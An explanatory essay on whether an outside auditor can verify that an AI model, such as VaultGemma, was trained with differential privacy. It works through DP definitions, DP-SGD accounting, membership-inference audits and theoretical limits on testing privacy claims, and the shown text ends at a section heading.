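# Can an outside auditor verify that an AI model was trained with differential privacy?

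## Differential privacy, private training and what an auditor can see

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced it for databases that answer statistical questions. The server computes the true answer, adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution, and returns the sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2020 US census, Apple and Google among the later users of differential privacy. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because models memorise training data. A language model can reproduce stretches of its training text word for word, including personal details. A developer who trains with differential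 privacy can prove a limit on the influence of any single stretch.

Google has released such a model. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained privately from the first step, and states its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone outside Google who wants to check this claim first has to know exactly what the two numbers mean.

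### The definition

The claim is about a procedure. A finished model is only one random draw from it. The literature's word for the procedure is mechanism: a randomised algorithm that takes in a dataset and puts out a result. For a trained model, the mechanism is the whole training algorithm and the model is its output. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

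Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. The guarantee is called pure when δ is zero and approximate otherwise. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. The guarantee is worst-case because the bound must hold for every pair of neighboring datasets and every set of outputs. One pair that violates the bound breaks the guarantee, even if the bound holds for all the others.

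The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record and how the two datasets being compared may differ. Under some definitions, one record is added or removed; under others, it is replaced with another record or with a blank. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same procedure has roughly twice the ε under the replacement definition. The record in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and repeated sequences count as separate records. The training mixture could include one document up to seven times. By the usual chaining argument, the guarantee for seven copies of a sequence together weakens to ε = 14, with a larger δ.

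An old survey technique, randomised response, shows where an ε comes from. A respondent faces an embarrassing yes-or-no question and flips a coin. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Treat her as a dataset of one record, whose neighbour is the same person with the opposite truth. The answer "yes" has probability 3/4 under one and 1/4 under the other, and "no" has the reverse. The ratio is never more than 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0. For any truth probability p above one half,

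ε = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a share s of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + s/2, so the pollster can still estimate s.

By the same formula, an ε of 2 corresponds to a respondent who tells the truth 88% of the time, and an ε of 8 to one who tells it 99.97% of the time. Values like 8 occur in practice. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which private training reached 60% accuracy at an ε near 1 and required an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%.

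A bad mechanism illustrates what the other parameter, δ, allows. Suppose a mechanism publishes Alice's full record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. The probability of publishing her record is δ if it is in the dataset and zero if it is not. Pure differential privacy would require δ to be at most e^ε times zero, so the mechanism fails at every finite ε. Yet it satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0. If the mechanism does the same independently for each of n records, the guarantee does not change, and it publishes nδ people's records on average.

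This is why δ has to be small compared with 1/n. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) ask for a δ below 1/n in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, and OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* gives 1/n² as a rule of thumb. VaultGemma's training corpus holds 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences before any changes from sampling and packing. That makes 1/n roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹, and the stated δ is of the same order. A publishing mechanism with that δ would expose about one sequence from the whole corpus. Training with Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because its δ falls steadily as the allowed ε increases. But the stated ε and δ alone could describe either kind of mechanism.

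### Privacy as a guessing problem

A fuller description starts from an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether it came from D or from D′, say with Alice's record or without it. The attacker can err by declaring her present when she is absent (a false positive) or absent when she is present (a false negative). Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy by the whole trade-off function, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate x. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when, for all neighbouring datasets, this curve never drops below

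f(x) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε x, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − x)}.

In randomised response, the natural test is to assume the reported answer is true. Its false positive and false negative rates are both one quarter, which puts it at the corner of the curve for ε = ln 3.

For mechanisms that add Gaussian noise, a smoother curve fits better. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP (Gaussian differential privacy) if telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The curve is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − x) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. One value of μ stands for a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for each ε ≥ 0:

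δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The table works out some values from these formulas. The verdicts are those of Dong and colleagues.

| μ | Error rate when both errors are equal | Most members an attack can detect at 1% false positives | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.4% | 2.0 | reasonably private |
| 1 | 31% | 9.2% | 4.4 | borderline |
| 3 | 7% | 75% | 16.7 | basically not private |
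| 6 | 0.1% | 99.99% | 42.8 | almost nothing promised |

The same guarantee can look stronger or weaker depending on how it is described. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed the full curve for a published image classifier from its settings. At a false positive rate of 10%, no attack could detect more than 61% of members. Someone who knew only the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have had to assume that an attack might detect up to 99.95%. They also show that ε values at different δ are not directly comparable, since a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian curve matched the cases they examined almost perfectly, but this is an empirical finding about particular settings, and one published (ε, δ) pair does not determine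 μ.

### How private training produces a claimed ε

Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence during training. They explain that adding noise to the weights after ordinary training fails because nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can move the final weights of a neural network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. DP-SGD changes each step as follows.

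1. Sample. Each of the n examples enters the batch independently with a small probability q.
2. Clip. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a bound C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction and loses four fifths of its size.
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
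4. Update. It divides by the expected batch size qn and moves the weights a small distance against the result.

Clipping makes the proof possible. An unusual example could otherwise have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one example shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so a step that used every example would satisfy μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ.

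Training takes thousands of steps, and each one leaks a little information about the training data. A privacy accountant is the program that adds up the leakage. For Gaussian mechanisms, steps with parameters μ₁, μ₂ and so on combine to √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). With σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the total would be √10,000 / 4 = 25 if every step used every example, which is effectively no privacy. Sampling makes the guarantee much stronger because, at q = 0.01, an example takes part in only about 100 steps and the attacker does not know which ones. If the attacker did know, μ would be about √100 / 4 = 2.5, which is still poor privacy. For these settings and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues proved ε ≈ 1.26 with their own accountant, while the best general theorem then available gave 9.34 for the same training run.

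Newer accountants compute the whole trade-off curve numerically. Gomez and colleagues treat these accountants' results as exact up to rounding, because attacks where the adversary chooses the entire training set come close to the computed limit. VaultGemma's ε came from an accountant of this type, applied to 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a σ of about 0.614.

The claimed ε comes from a theorem about an algorithm, and it applies to a real model only if the code did what the theorem assumes. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect noise calibration and faulty sampling among the ways the code may depart from those assumptions. Many developers shuffle the data and cut it into fixed batches, because that works better in practice, and then quote the ε for independent sampling. Modi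 and colleagues call this ε heuristic, since the theorem does not formally apply.

### What the guarantee covers

Under the post-processing rule, nothing done to the output of a private mechanism can weaken its guarantee, provided it doesn't involve going back to the data. If a model's weights are (ε, δ)-differentially private, the same guarantee covers a compressed copy of the model and all the answers it gives through an API (the interface through which customers send prompts and receive replies), over any number of queries.

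An auditor can use the rule to disprove a privacy claim. If someone with only API answers can tell neighbouring datasets apart better than the stated guarantee allows, the weights cannot be as private as the developer claims. But even if attacks through the API reveal little, someone with the weights could still learn much more.

The guarantee also covers only the data used in the private training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for companies that fine-tune an existing model on their own records. It protects those records, but not whatever the base model memorised in earlier, ordinary training. Private training also doesn't protect what users later type in. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at ε of 2, 4 and 8, then matched the model's internal activations to the 1,500 new text passages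 that had produced them. The matching succeeded every time at every ε. This does not violate differential privacy, because those passages were never training data.

### Attacks, canaries and levels of access

The standard way to measure leakage is membership inference, which means guessing from a model whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest version computes the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if the error is unusually low. Differential privacy limits how accurate such guesses can be, so guesses more accurate than the limit allows are evidence against the claim that the model was trained with it. Ordinary records reveal little, because a model can do well on them without having seen them. Auditors therefore add canaries, which are records chosen to have a detectable influence on the model. One example is an image with a wrong label, which the model will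 predict only if it has memorised the image. A stronger test inserts a chosen gradient directly into the training steps instead of a record, but this requires control over the training code.

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what they can see. Modi and colleagues complain that authors use the common labels "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently, so it is safer to state what the auditor can access.

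With API access, which is all that customers of a closed commercial model have, the auditor can send inputs and read answers, sometimes with their probabilities. With the final weights, as for VaultGemma, the auditor can compute the exact error and gradient on any record, as often as they like and without the developer's knowledge. Neither kind of access lets the auditor see how the weights were produced.

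A further level of access exposes every intermediate update. Outsiders rarely get it, except in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and exchange updates. It still matters because the standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who has seen every update. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the proof assumes this because researchers do not know how to prove the guarantee otherwise. Against an attacker who has only the final model, the true ε may well be smaller than the claimed one, so even the best attack on the final weights is likely to show less leakage than the claimed ε allows, even if the training was done correctly.

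The last level of access is to the source code and the training data. An auditor with both can read how the program samples records and clips gradients, look for errors, and run the training again with a record added or removed. Planting a canary also requires access to the training set before training starts, which ordinarily only the developer has.

The true ε of an honest and correctly built system lies between the audited ε and the claimed ε. The claimed ε is an upper bound from the developer's proof. The audited ε is a lower bound from an attack, and it holds with a stated statistical confidence, such as 95%. If the audited value is above the claimed one, the attack has refuted the claim at that confidence. If it is below, the mechanism may be as private as the developer states, or the attack may have been too weak to show that it is not. The developer can examine the code and the data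 to decide between the two. An outsider has neither, so the question is how much the outputs alone can reveal.

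## What it means to verify a privacy claim from outside

In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) formalized this question by asking how many times an outsider would have to run a mechanism to check its privacy guarantee. The software that companies used for differential privacy was often proprietary. Google had published a full description of one of its algorithms, but Apple's white paper and patent left many questions about what its devices actually ran.

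### The tester

In their set-up the auditor picks a dataset, feeds it to the mechanism and receives one output, drawn afresh each time. The auditor does this with m different datasets and runs the mechanism r times on each, which makes mr queries in all. For a trained model, one query of this kind is a complete training run. An algorithm that turns the outputs into a verdict is a tester for a claimed (ε, δ), with proximity parameter α, if it meets two conditions:

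- **Completeness.** If the mechanism satisfies the claimed guarantee, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If the mechanism is α-far from the claimed guarantee, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The 2/3 is a convention. An auditor who repeats the whole test 23 times and takes the majority result is right more than 95% of the time.

For pure differential privacy, a mechanism is α-far if its true ε exceeds the claimed one by more than α. For approximate differential privacy, Gilbert and McMillan hold ε fixed and look for the smallest δ at which the mechanism would be private. It is α-far if that δ exceeds the claimed one by more than α. If a mechanism misses its guarantee by less than α, the tester may answer either way.

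Any test needs a gap between the mechanisms it must accept and those it must reject. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (Shi and Ma, 2025) gives the example of a mechanism whose outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 on one dataset and mean 1 on its neighbour. If its guarantee is the strongest those two distributions allow, moving the second mean to 1 + ζ violates it for any ζ above zero. But when ζ is small enough, the outputs are practically identical to those of the honest mechanism, so an auditor with a fixed number of runs who nearly always accepts the honest mechanism will nearly always accept the other one too.

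How much a passed test shows therefore depends on the size of α. VaultGemma's claim has a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if an auditor could test it at α = 10⁻⁶, a mechanism whose δ was about 9,000 times the claimed value could still pass.

### Testing with known probabilities

Dixit, Jha and Thakurta (2012) had already treated privacy as a property to test in *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution*, but with much more access than Gilbert and McMillan assumed. The 2012 paper assumes an oracle that returns the exact probability that M(D) = o for any dataset D and output o. It describes this as a white-box setting, in which the auditor has the complete source code.

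With the probabilities in hand, pure differential privacy becomes a statement about how fast a function can change. For each output o, define

λₒ(D) = (1/ε) · ln Pr[M(D) = o].

The mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when each of these functions changes by at most 1 whenever one record changes. Such a function is called Lipschitz, and fast algorithms for spot-checking this property already existed. Dixit and colleagues run one of these algorithms for each of the N possible outputs. There are 2^d possible datasets of d yes-or-no records, but the time per output grows only polynomially in d, provided the records are independent.

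If this test rejects, it is certain that the function is not Lipschitz and the claim is false. Acceptance means only that, with high probability, the guarantee holds (perhaps with a slightly larger ε) on all datasets outside some set that is improbable under an assumed distribution of the data. The published version of *Testing the Lipschitz property over product distributions with applications to data privacy* (Dixit, Jha and colleagues, 2013) calls this "differential privacy on typical datasets". The exclusion matters because one person's very unusual record may be what makes a dataset untypical.

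In the coin-flipping survey, for a respondent whose true answer is yes, the oracle would return probabilities of 3/4 for "yes" and 1/4 for "no", and the auditor could immediately calculate ε = ln 3. An auditor who can only run the survey has to estimate those probabilities from the answers. After 100 answers, the share of yeses is typically still off by about four percentage points, so even an auditor who knows the formula for ε can only place it between roughly 0.9 and 1.3. For a neural network, the oracle would have to return the probability that training ends in one exact set of weights. Nobody can compute that, so the auditor has to rely on samples.

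### Refuting and certifying

An auditor can sometimes catch a false claim by sampling a mechanism's outputs. In *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a program that searches for counterexamples to pure differential privacy, each made up of two neighbouring datasets and a set of outputs that together violate the bound. The program runs the mechanism many times on each of several small dataset pairs, then picks the pair and output set that appear to violate the bound most. It tests that choice on fresh outputs, because the worst of many candidates may look bad by chance. The program found counterexamples to a variety of incorrect published algorithms within seconds.

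Suppose a pollster claims ε = 0.5 for the coin-flipping survey, whose true ε is 1.1. The auditor runs the survey 1,000 times for a respondent whose true answer is yes and 1,000 times for one whose true answer is no, and counts 750 yeses in the first batch and 250 in the second. At 95% confidence, the probability of a yes is at least 0.72 for the first respondent and at most 0.28 for the second. The audited ε is then ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94, which is above the claimed 0.5 and refutes the claim. Auditors of trained models also compare the audited ε with the claimed one. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) counts an audited δ above the claimed δ at the same ε as evidence of a violation too.

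To certify differential privacy, an auditor must show that the bound holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs. Thirty yes-or-no records already make about a billion possible datasets and 16 billion neighbouring pairs. *Eureka*, by Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, proves that with that many possible datasets, no efficient black-box method can estimate (ε, δ) for arbitrary mechanisms, even if sizeable errors are allowed. It instead proposes relative differential privacy, which covers only a finite list of datasets and the neighbours made by deleting one record from them. This is manageable for a medical study with a few thousand patients, but a single training set of VaultGemma's size has about 12.7 billion such neighbours, and each would need many training runs.

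Shi and Ma prove that certifying a mechanism is impossible in general, even for a single fixed pair of datasets, D and D′. They assume only that the outputs are real numbers, and show that an auditor who nearly always accepts mechanisms that meet the guarantee will also nearly always accept some mechanism that misses it by a wide margin. For example, suppose a mechanism picks its output from an enormous list of random-looking numbers, half reserved for D and half for D′. Anyone with the list can identify the dataset from one output, but an auditor without it sees two batches of numbers with no repeats, just as if both datasets drew on the whole list. Gilbert and McMillan avoid this problem by assuming a finite number N of possible outputs, though testing then gets harder as N grows.

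An audit run at 95% confidence wrongly rejects a mechanism that satisfies its claimed guarantee at most 5% of the time. Annamalai and colleagues write that if the auditor fails to refute a guarantee, clients can be assured at such a confidence level that it holds, but the 5% limit doesn't support that conclusion. A program that accepts every claim also meets the limit, so in Gilbert and McMillan's terms it has perfect completeness and no soundness. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that such a program fits their basic definition of an auditing algorithm, and they add further requirements to exclude it.

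Audits that return a number can mislead in the same way. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), the lower bounds from classic audits approach the true values only if the auditor chooses the right pair of datasets, guesses well and runs the mechanism often enough. A low audited ε may therefore simply be the result of a poorly chosen pair.

### How a tester becomes an attack

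A sound tester would have to catch every mechanism that is far from private, including those designed to evade it. Gilbert and McMillan's Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on how hard this is by showing that anyone with such a tester also has an attack.

The attack is a guessing game in which someone with a description of a mechanism M receives r independent outputs, all made from the same one of two datasets, and guesses which dataset was used. The two datasets are r-distinguishable under M if the guesser can be right with probability at least 2/3, whichever dataset was used. By the theorem, if there is a tester for (ε, δ)-differential privacy with proximity parameter α that uses r runs per dataset, then every mechanism that is α-far from (ε, δ)-private has a pair of neighbouring datasets that are r-distinguishable.

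The proof builds the attack out of the tester.

1. Take any mechanism M that is α-far from private. Its privacy parameters are those of its worst pair, so there are neighbouring datasets D and D′ whose two output distributions are α-far from private on their own.
2. The attacker receives r outputs, all from M(D) or all from M(D′), and does not know which.
3. Using the description of M, the attacker generates r more outputs from M(D). These cost computing time but require nothing further from the victim.
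4. The attacker hands both batches to the tester, as if they came from some unknown mechanism run r times on each of two neighbouring datasets.
5. If the received outputs came from D, the two batches have the same distribution. A mechanism that behaves identically on both datasets is perfectly private, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so by completeness the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
6. If they came from D′, the batches come from the pair chosen in step 1, which is α-far from private. By soundness the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.
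7. The attacker answers "D" when the tester accepts and "D′" when it rejects. Either way the answer is right with probability at least 2/3.

The argument also applies to a tester that receives a description of the mechanism along with the samples but does not trust it. The attacker supplies a description in which both datasets produce the outputs of M(D). If the samples came from D, the description is accurate and the tester must accept, as before. If they came from D′, the description is false, but soundness requires the tester to reject a far mechanism whatever the description.

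Researchers mostly use the theorem in reverse, to derive a lower bound from the violation that is hardest to detect. If someone can construct a mechanism that is α-far from private, but no neighbouring pair of datasets can be distinguished with fewer than R outputs, then every tester needs at least R runs per dataset.

### Can whatever is verifiable be broken?

Gilbert and McMillan conclude that verifiability and privacy are directly at odds, and that outsiders cannot efficiently verify a strong guarantee. Their proof gives an attack on mechanisms that are α-far from private, but it does not show that an honest mechanism that passes the test is open to the same attack. The conclusion applies to honest mechanisms only indirectly, when α is small. A mechanism just over the α threshold then leaks hardly more than the claim permits, and r outputs are enough to break it, so the claim itself cannot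 offer much protection against an attacker with r outputs.

The auditor may run the mechanism r times on the same dataset, but someone attacking a published model usually has only one output, the model itself. Extra API queries do not give the attacker more outputs, because the answers are post-processing of that one model.

The Gaussian case can be worked out exactly. Let the outputs have mean 0 on D and mean μ on D′, with variance 1 on both. The best test averages the r outputs and answers "D′" if the average is above μ/2. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) bases its analysis of repeated releases on the fact that sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, and the same fact settles this case. The average has variance 1/r, so each kind of error has probability Φ(−μ√r / 2). Setting this equal to 1/3 gives μ√r / 2 = 0.431, and therefore

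r ≈ 0.74 / μ².

At μ = 0.1, that is 75 runs. A mechanism with μ = 0.1 is very private, with an ε of about 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who holds one output is wrong 48% of the time, barely better than chance. With 75 outputs, the error falls to one third. The 75 releases together have a μ of 0.87, by the square-root rule for combining Gaussian mechanisms, and an ε of about 3.7 at the same δ. A developer who retrained once a month on the same records, with fresh noise each time, would need more than six years to publish that many models.

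So verifying such a guarantee does not break the privacy of the one model that the public has. The conflict is more serious for a mechanism that reports on the same people repeatedly, because an attacker can collect the r outputs by waiting. The attacker in the proof also needs to know which pair D and D′ to attack, and every record in them except the one that differs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable pair exists but gives no way to find it.

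For weaker guarantees, the theorem requires very few outputs. At μ = 1, one output brings the error down to 31%, so the Gaussian example doesn't rule out even a tester that sees only one output. VaultGemma's published pair would fit a Gaussian curve with μ of about 0.33, if its true curve were Gaussian, and seven outputs would then be enough. Seven training runs of a one-billion-parameter model are expensive but possible for a large company, so outsiders with enough money could audit the model if auditing were only as hard as telling two Gaussians apart.

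### What trust in the mechanism's form is worth

An auditor who knows that the outputs are Gaussian can test how much the mean output shifts between two datasets, as well as whether it shifts at all. Suppose the developer claims that this shift, μ, is 0.1, and the auditor wants to reject any μ of 0.2 or more. The variance is 1 and the direction of the shift is known. The auditor runs the mechanism on both datasets and rejects the claim if the second average is more than 0.15 above the first. With 149 runs per dataset, both error probabilities fall below one third. No other property of the outputs needs testing for this pair, because the privacy of a Gaussian mechanism with known variance depends only on μ.

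Suppose the developer's program almost always adds the right noise, but each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of printing the differing record in full if the dataset contains it. This breaks any guarantee with a δ of 10⁻⁵. The auditor who makes 149 runs on each dataset has a 1.5% chance of seeing the leak. Seeing it with probability 2/3 takes about 11,000 runs, and a rarer leak would take proportionally more. A mechanism's guarantee can therefore take many runs to check even when two datasets are easy to tell apart. For pure differential privacy, where even the rarest leak counts, no finite number of runs is enough to verify the guarantee.

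Gilbert and McMillan make the same point about their own theorem. If the auditor knows and trusts the algorithm, a feasible number of samples may be enough, for example to estimate a mean. They assume nothing about the form of the distributions because the algorithm's owner may be an adversary.

Shi and Ma get around their own impossibility result by assuming that the higher an output is, the more strongly it points to the same one of the two datasets. Gaussian noise of fixed variance and Laplace noise, both standard choices, satisfy this assumption. The auditor then only has to check cut-off points along a line, and if the claimed and actual guarantees differ by a clear margin, the chance of missing a violation shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2023), Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues studied mechanisms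 that add noise to each person's value separately. If the probability density of the outputs changes only gradually across a bounded interval, they can estimate ε with guaranteed precision from a simple histogram. In their experiments with Laplace noise, about 1/400 of the samples required by the theory were enough.

These savings are hard to carry over to a trained model. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise at each of thousands of steps, and no simple formula describes the distribution of the final weights. An outsider also cannot confirm from the weights that the program added noise in the way the developer describes. Ding and colleagues warn that their counterexample search is not meant to catch a developer who hides a back door in an algorithm that appears private. An auditor who assumes Gaussian outputs can detect that the noise is too small by measuring the spread of the outputs, but that assumption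 excludes the possibility that the program occasionally prints a record.

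## Why pure differential privacy cannot be tested

Because pure differential privacy has to hold even for outputs that hardly ever appear, no tester can verify it with a finite number of runs. Gilbert and McMillan prove this in their Theorem 10 for any claimed ε above zero and any proximity parameter α. Their result needs a mechanism with only two possible outputs, whereas Shi and Ma's impossibility result needed one with an enormous number of them.

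### Two mechanisms that look alike

The proof compares two mechanisms that output ψ rarely and ω otherwise. It uses one fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and a number A greater than 2ε + α. Increasing A makes ψ rarer.

| | Probability of ψ on D | Probability of ψ on D′ | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mechanism | e^(−A−ε) | e^(−A) | e^ε |
| Far mechanism | e^(−A−ε) | e^(−2A) | e^(A−ε) |

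The private mechanism meets the claim exactly. Its ratio for ψ is e^ε, and its ratio for ω is very close to 1 because ω is almost certain on both datasets. The far mechanism has a true ε of A − ε, which exceeds the claimed ε by more than α because A is greater than 2ε + α. A tester therefore has to reject it.

If ε = 1 and A = 20, both mechanisms print ψ about once in 1.3 billion runs on D. On D′, the private mechanism prints it about once in 485 million runs, and the far mechanism about once in 2.4 × 10¹⁷ runs. The far mechanism's true ε is 19, yet an auditor who runs either mechanism a million times on each dataset will almost certainly see only ω.

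### The proof

Suppose a tester exists that uses r runs on each dataset.

1. The tester accepts the private mechanism with probability at least 2/3 and the far one with probability at most 1/3. The probability of acceptance therefore differs by at least 1/3. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that any event can show, so the distance between the two mechanisms' full sets of 2r outputs is at least 1/3. This step is Le Cam's method.
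2. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Divergences of independent runs add up. The r runs on D contribute nothing, because the two mechanisms behave identically there. If K₁ is the divergence for one run on D′, then 1/3 ≤ √(rK₁/2), which gives r ≥ 2/(9K₁).
3. On D′, ψ has probability e^(−A) under the private mechanism and e^(−2A) under the far one. Hence

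   K₁ = A·e^(−A) + (1 − e^(−A)) · ln[(1 − e^(−A)) / (1 − e^(−2A))].

The logarithm in the second term equals −ln(1 + e^(−A)), or about −e^(−A), so K₁ ≈ (A − 1)e^(−A). Substituting gives r ≥ (2/9) · e^A / (A − 1), which is of order e^A/A. The tester's r depends only on ε and α, while A can be arbitrarily large. For a large enough A, this lower bound exceeds r, which is a contradiction.

In step 2 of the printed proof, Gilbert and McMillan label the divergence as the one between the two mechanisms on D, which is zero, but they then evaluate the correct formula, for D′.

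The bound is about 5.7 million runs per dataset at A = 20 and about 80 billion at A = 30. This bound, which comes from Pinsker's inequality, is too low. In a single run on D′, the probabilities of any event under the two mechanisms differ by less than e^(−A), so over r runs they differ by less than r·e^(−A). For the difference to reach 1/3, r must be at least e^A/3, which is about 160 million at A = 20 and 3.6 trillion at A = 30.

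Making the auditor more lenient by raising α does not make the test easier. A larger α normally helps because the mechanisms the test has to reject are further from the claim, but here it only raises the minimum value of A. The far mechanism's true ε grows with A, so within this family the worst violations are the hardest to find.

### Letting the auditor decide when to stop

Theorem 10 covers an auditor who fixes the number of runs in advance. Gorla and colleagues prove that an auditor who decides when to stop based on the samples so far also fails. Their theorem covers every procedure that estimates ε for a pair of inputs and is certain to stop eventually, even with no cap on the number of samples. For each such procedure, there is a mechanism on which it fails, even if the auditor only needs an estimate within 100 of the true ε, and only 1% of the time.

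The proof starts from a mechanism that always gives the common output. The procedure must stop on this mechanism, and with high probability it does so within some number n₀ of samples. A second mechanism gives the rare output with probability d, far below 1/n₀, on one input and d/h on the other. The procedure will most likely still see only common outputs and return the same kind of estimate. But the true ε is now at least ln h, and the samples it sees do not depend on h. For any estimate, a large enough h therefore makes the error exceed the permitted limit.

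Gorla and colleagues add that their result rules out even procedures that only try to disprove privacy. This is right for procedures that must eventually stop. An auditor who never announces a pass and keeps sampling indefinitely can still catch a violation, at least for a given pair of datasets and a finite number of possible outputs. For example, an auditor could test the far mechanism with ε = 1 and A = 20 by running both datasets equally often. If the privacy claim were true, each appearance of ψ would come from D with probability at most 73%. Ten appearances in a row from D would have a probability of at most about 4%, low enough to reject the claim at 95% confidence. Collecting ten appearances takes about 13 billion runs on each dataset. Theorem 10 therefore leaves refutation possible, but an auditor who has found no violation can never conclude that they have sampled enough.

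### Knowing the average does not help

A developer might disclose what the mechanism is supposed to compute. If the noise averages to zero, the auditor then knows the mean output on each dataset. Gilbert and McMillan's Proposition 15 shows that knowing these means does not help the auditor test for pure differential privacy.

Suppose the outputs are the numbers 1 to N, and some mechanism satisfies the claim, has the stated means and never returns N. An altered version behaves the same on D′, but on D it returns N with probability e^(−A) and otherwise behaves like the original. The output N now has a positive probability on D and zero probability on D′, so the altered version does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε. A tester must accept the original and reject the altered version, yet their outputs differ with probability at most e^(−A) per run. The tester again needs at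 least e^A/3 runs, and because A can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of runs is enough.

With N = 100, a mean of 50 on D and A = 20, the change raises that mean by one ten-millionth. This makes the stated mean slightly wrong, but the auditor would need a huge number of runs to detect the error. The proposition requires that some private mechanism has the stated means. If the developer stated means of 1 on D and 100 on D′, the mechanism would have to print 1 every time on D and 100 every time on D′, and the auditor could reject the claim without running anything.

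Gilbert and McMillan explain that side information helps roughly in proportion to how hard it is to obtain from samples and how much it reveals about privacy. Means are easy to estimate and reveal little. A full list of output probabilities reveals much more, and allows a finite test of pure privacy if p_min is above zero.

### Rényi and concentrated privacy

Some relaxations of pure privacy average over outputs, which might seem to make rare ones harmless. Rényi differential privacy, which is convenient for adding up the leakage of several mechanisms, limits the quantity

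(1/(λ − 1)) · ln Σ P(o)^λ · Q(o)^(1−λ),

where P and Q are the output distributions on the two datasets, the sum runs over all outputs o, and λ > 1 is called the order. Concentrated differential privacy limits the average of the privacy loss (the logarithm of P(o)/Q(o)) and how far the loss strays from that average.

Gilbert and McMillan remark, without writing out the proofs, that many of their results for pure privacy extend to both Rényi and concentrated differential privacy. They extend because two distributions can be almost identical in total variation while their Rényi or concentrated privacy parameters are infinite. The altered mechanism of Proposition 15 shows this for all orders, because an output with Q(o) = 0 and P(o) > 0 makes both the sum and the average privacy loss infinite. The exact mechanisms of Theorem 10 do not show it for every order, because in the far mechanism ψ adds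 e^((λ−2)A − λε) to the sum, which grows with A only when λ is above 2.

Gorla and colleagues call the Rényi case more surprising than the pure one, and their proof uses no zero probabilities. At order 2, suppose the rare output has probability 10⁻⁶ on one input and 10⁻¹⁵ on the other. It contributes (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 to the sum whose logarithm is the divergence, so the divergence is at least ln 1,000, about 6.9. Making the first probability ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller leaves that contribution unchanged. An adversary can therefore make the output as rare as they want without reducing the violation.

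### What smoothness restores

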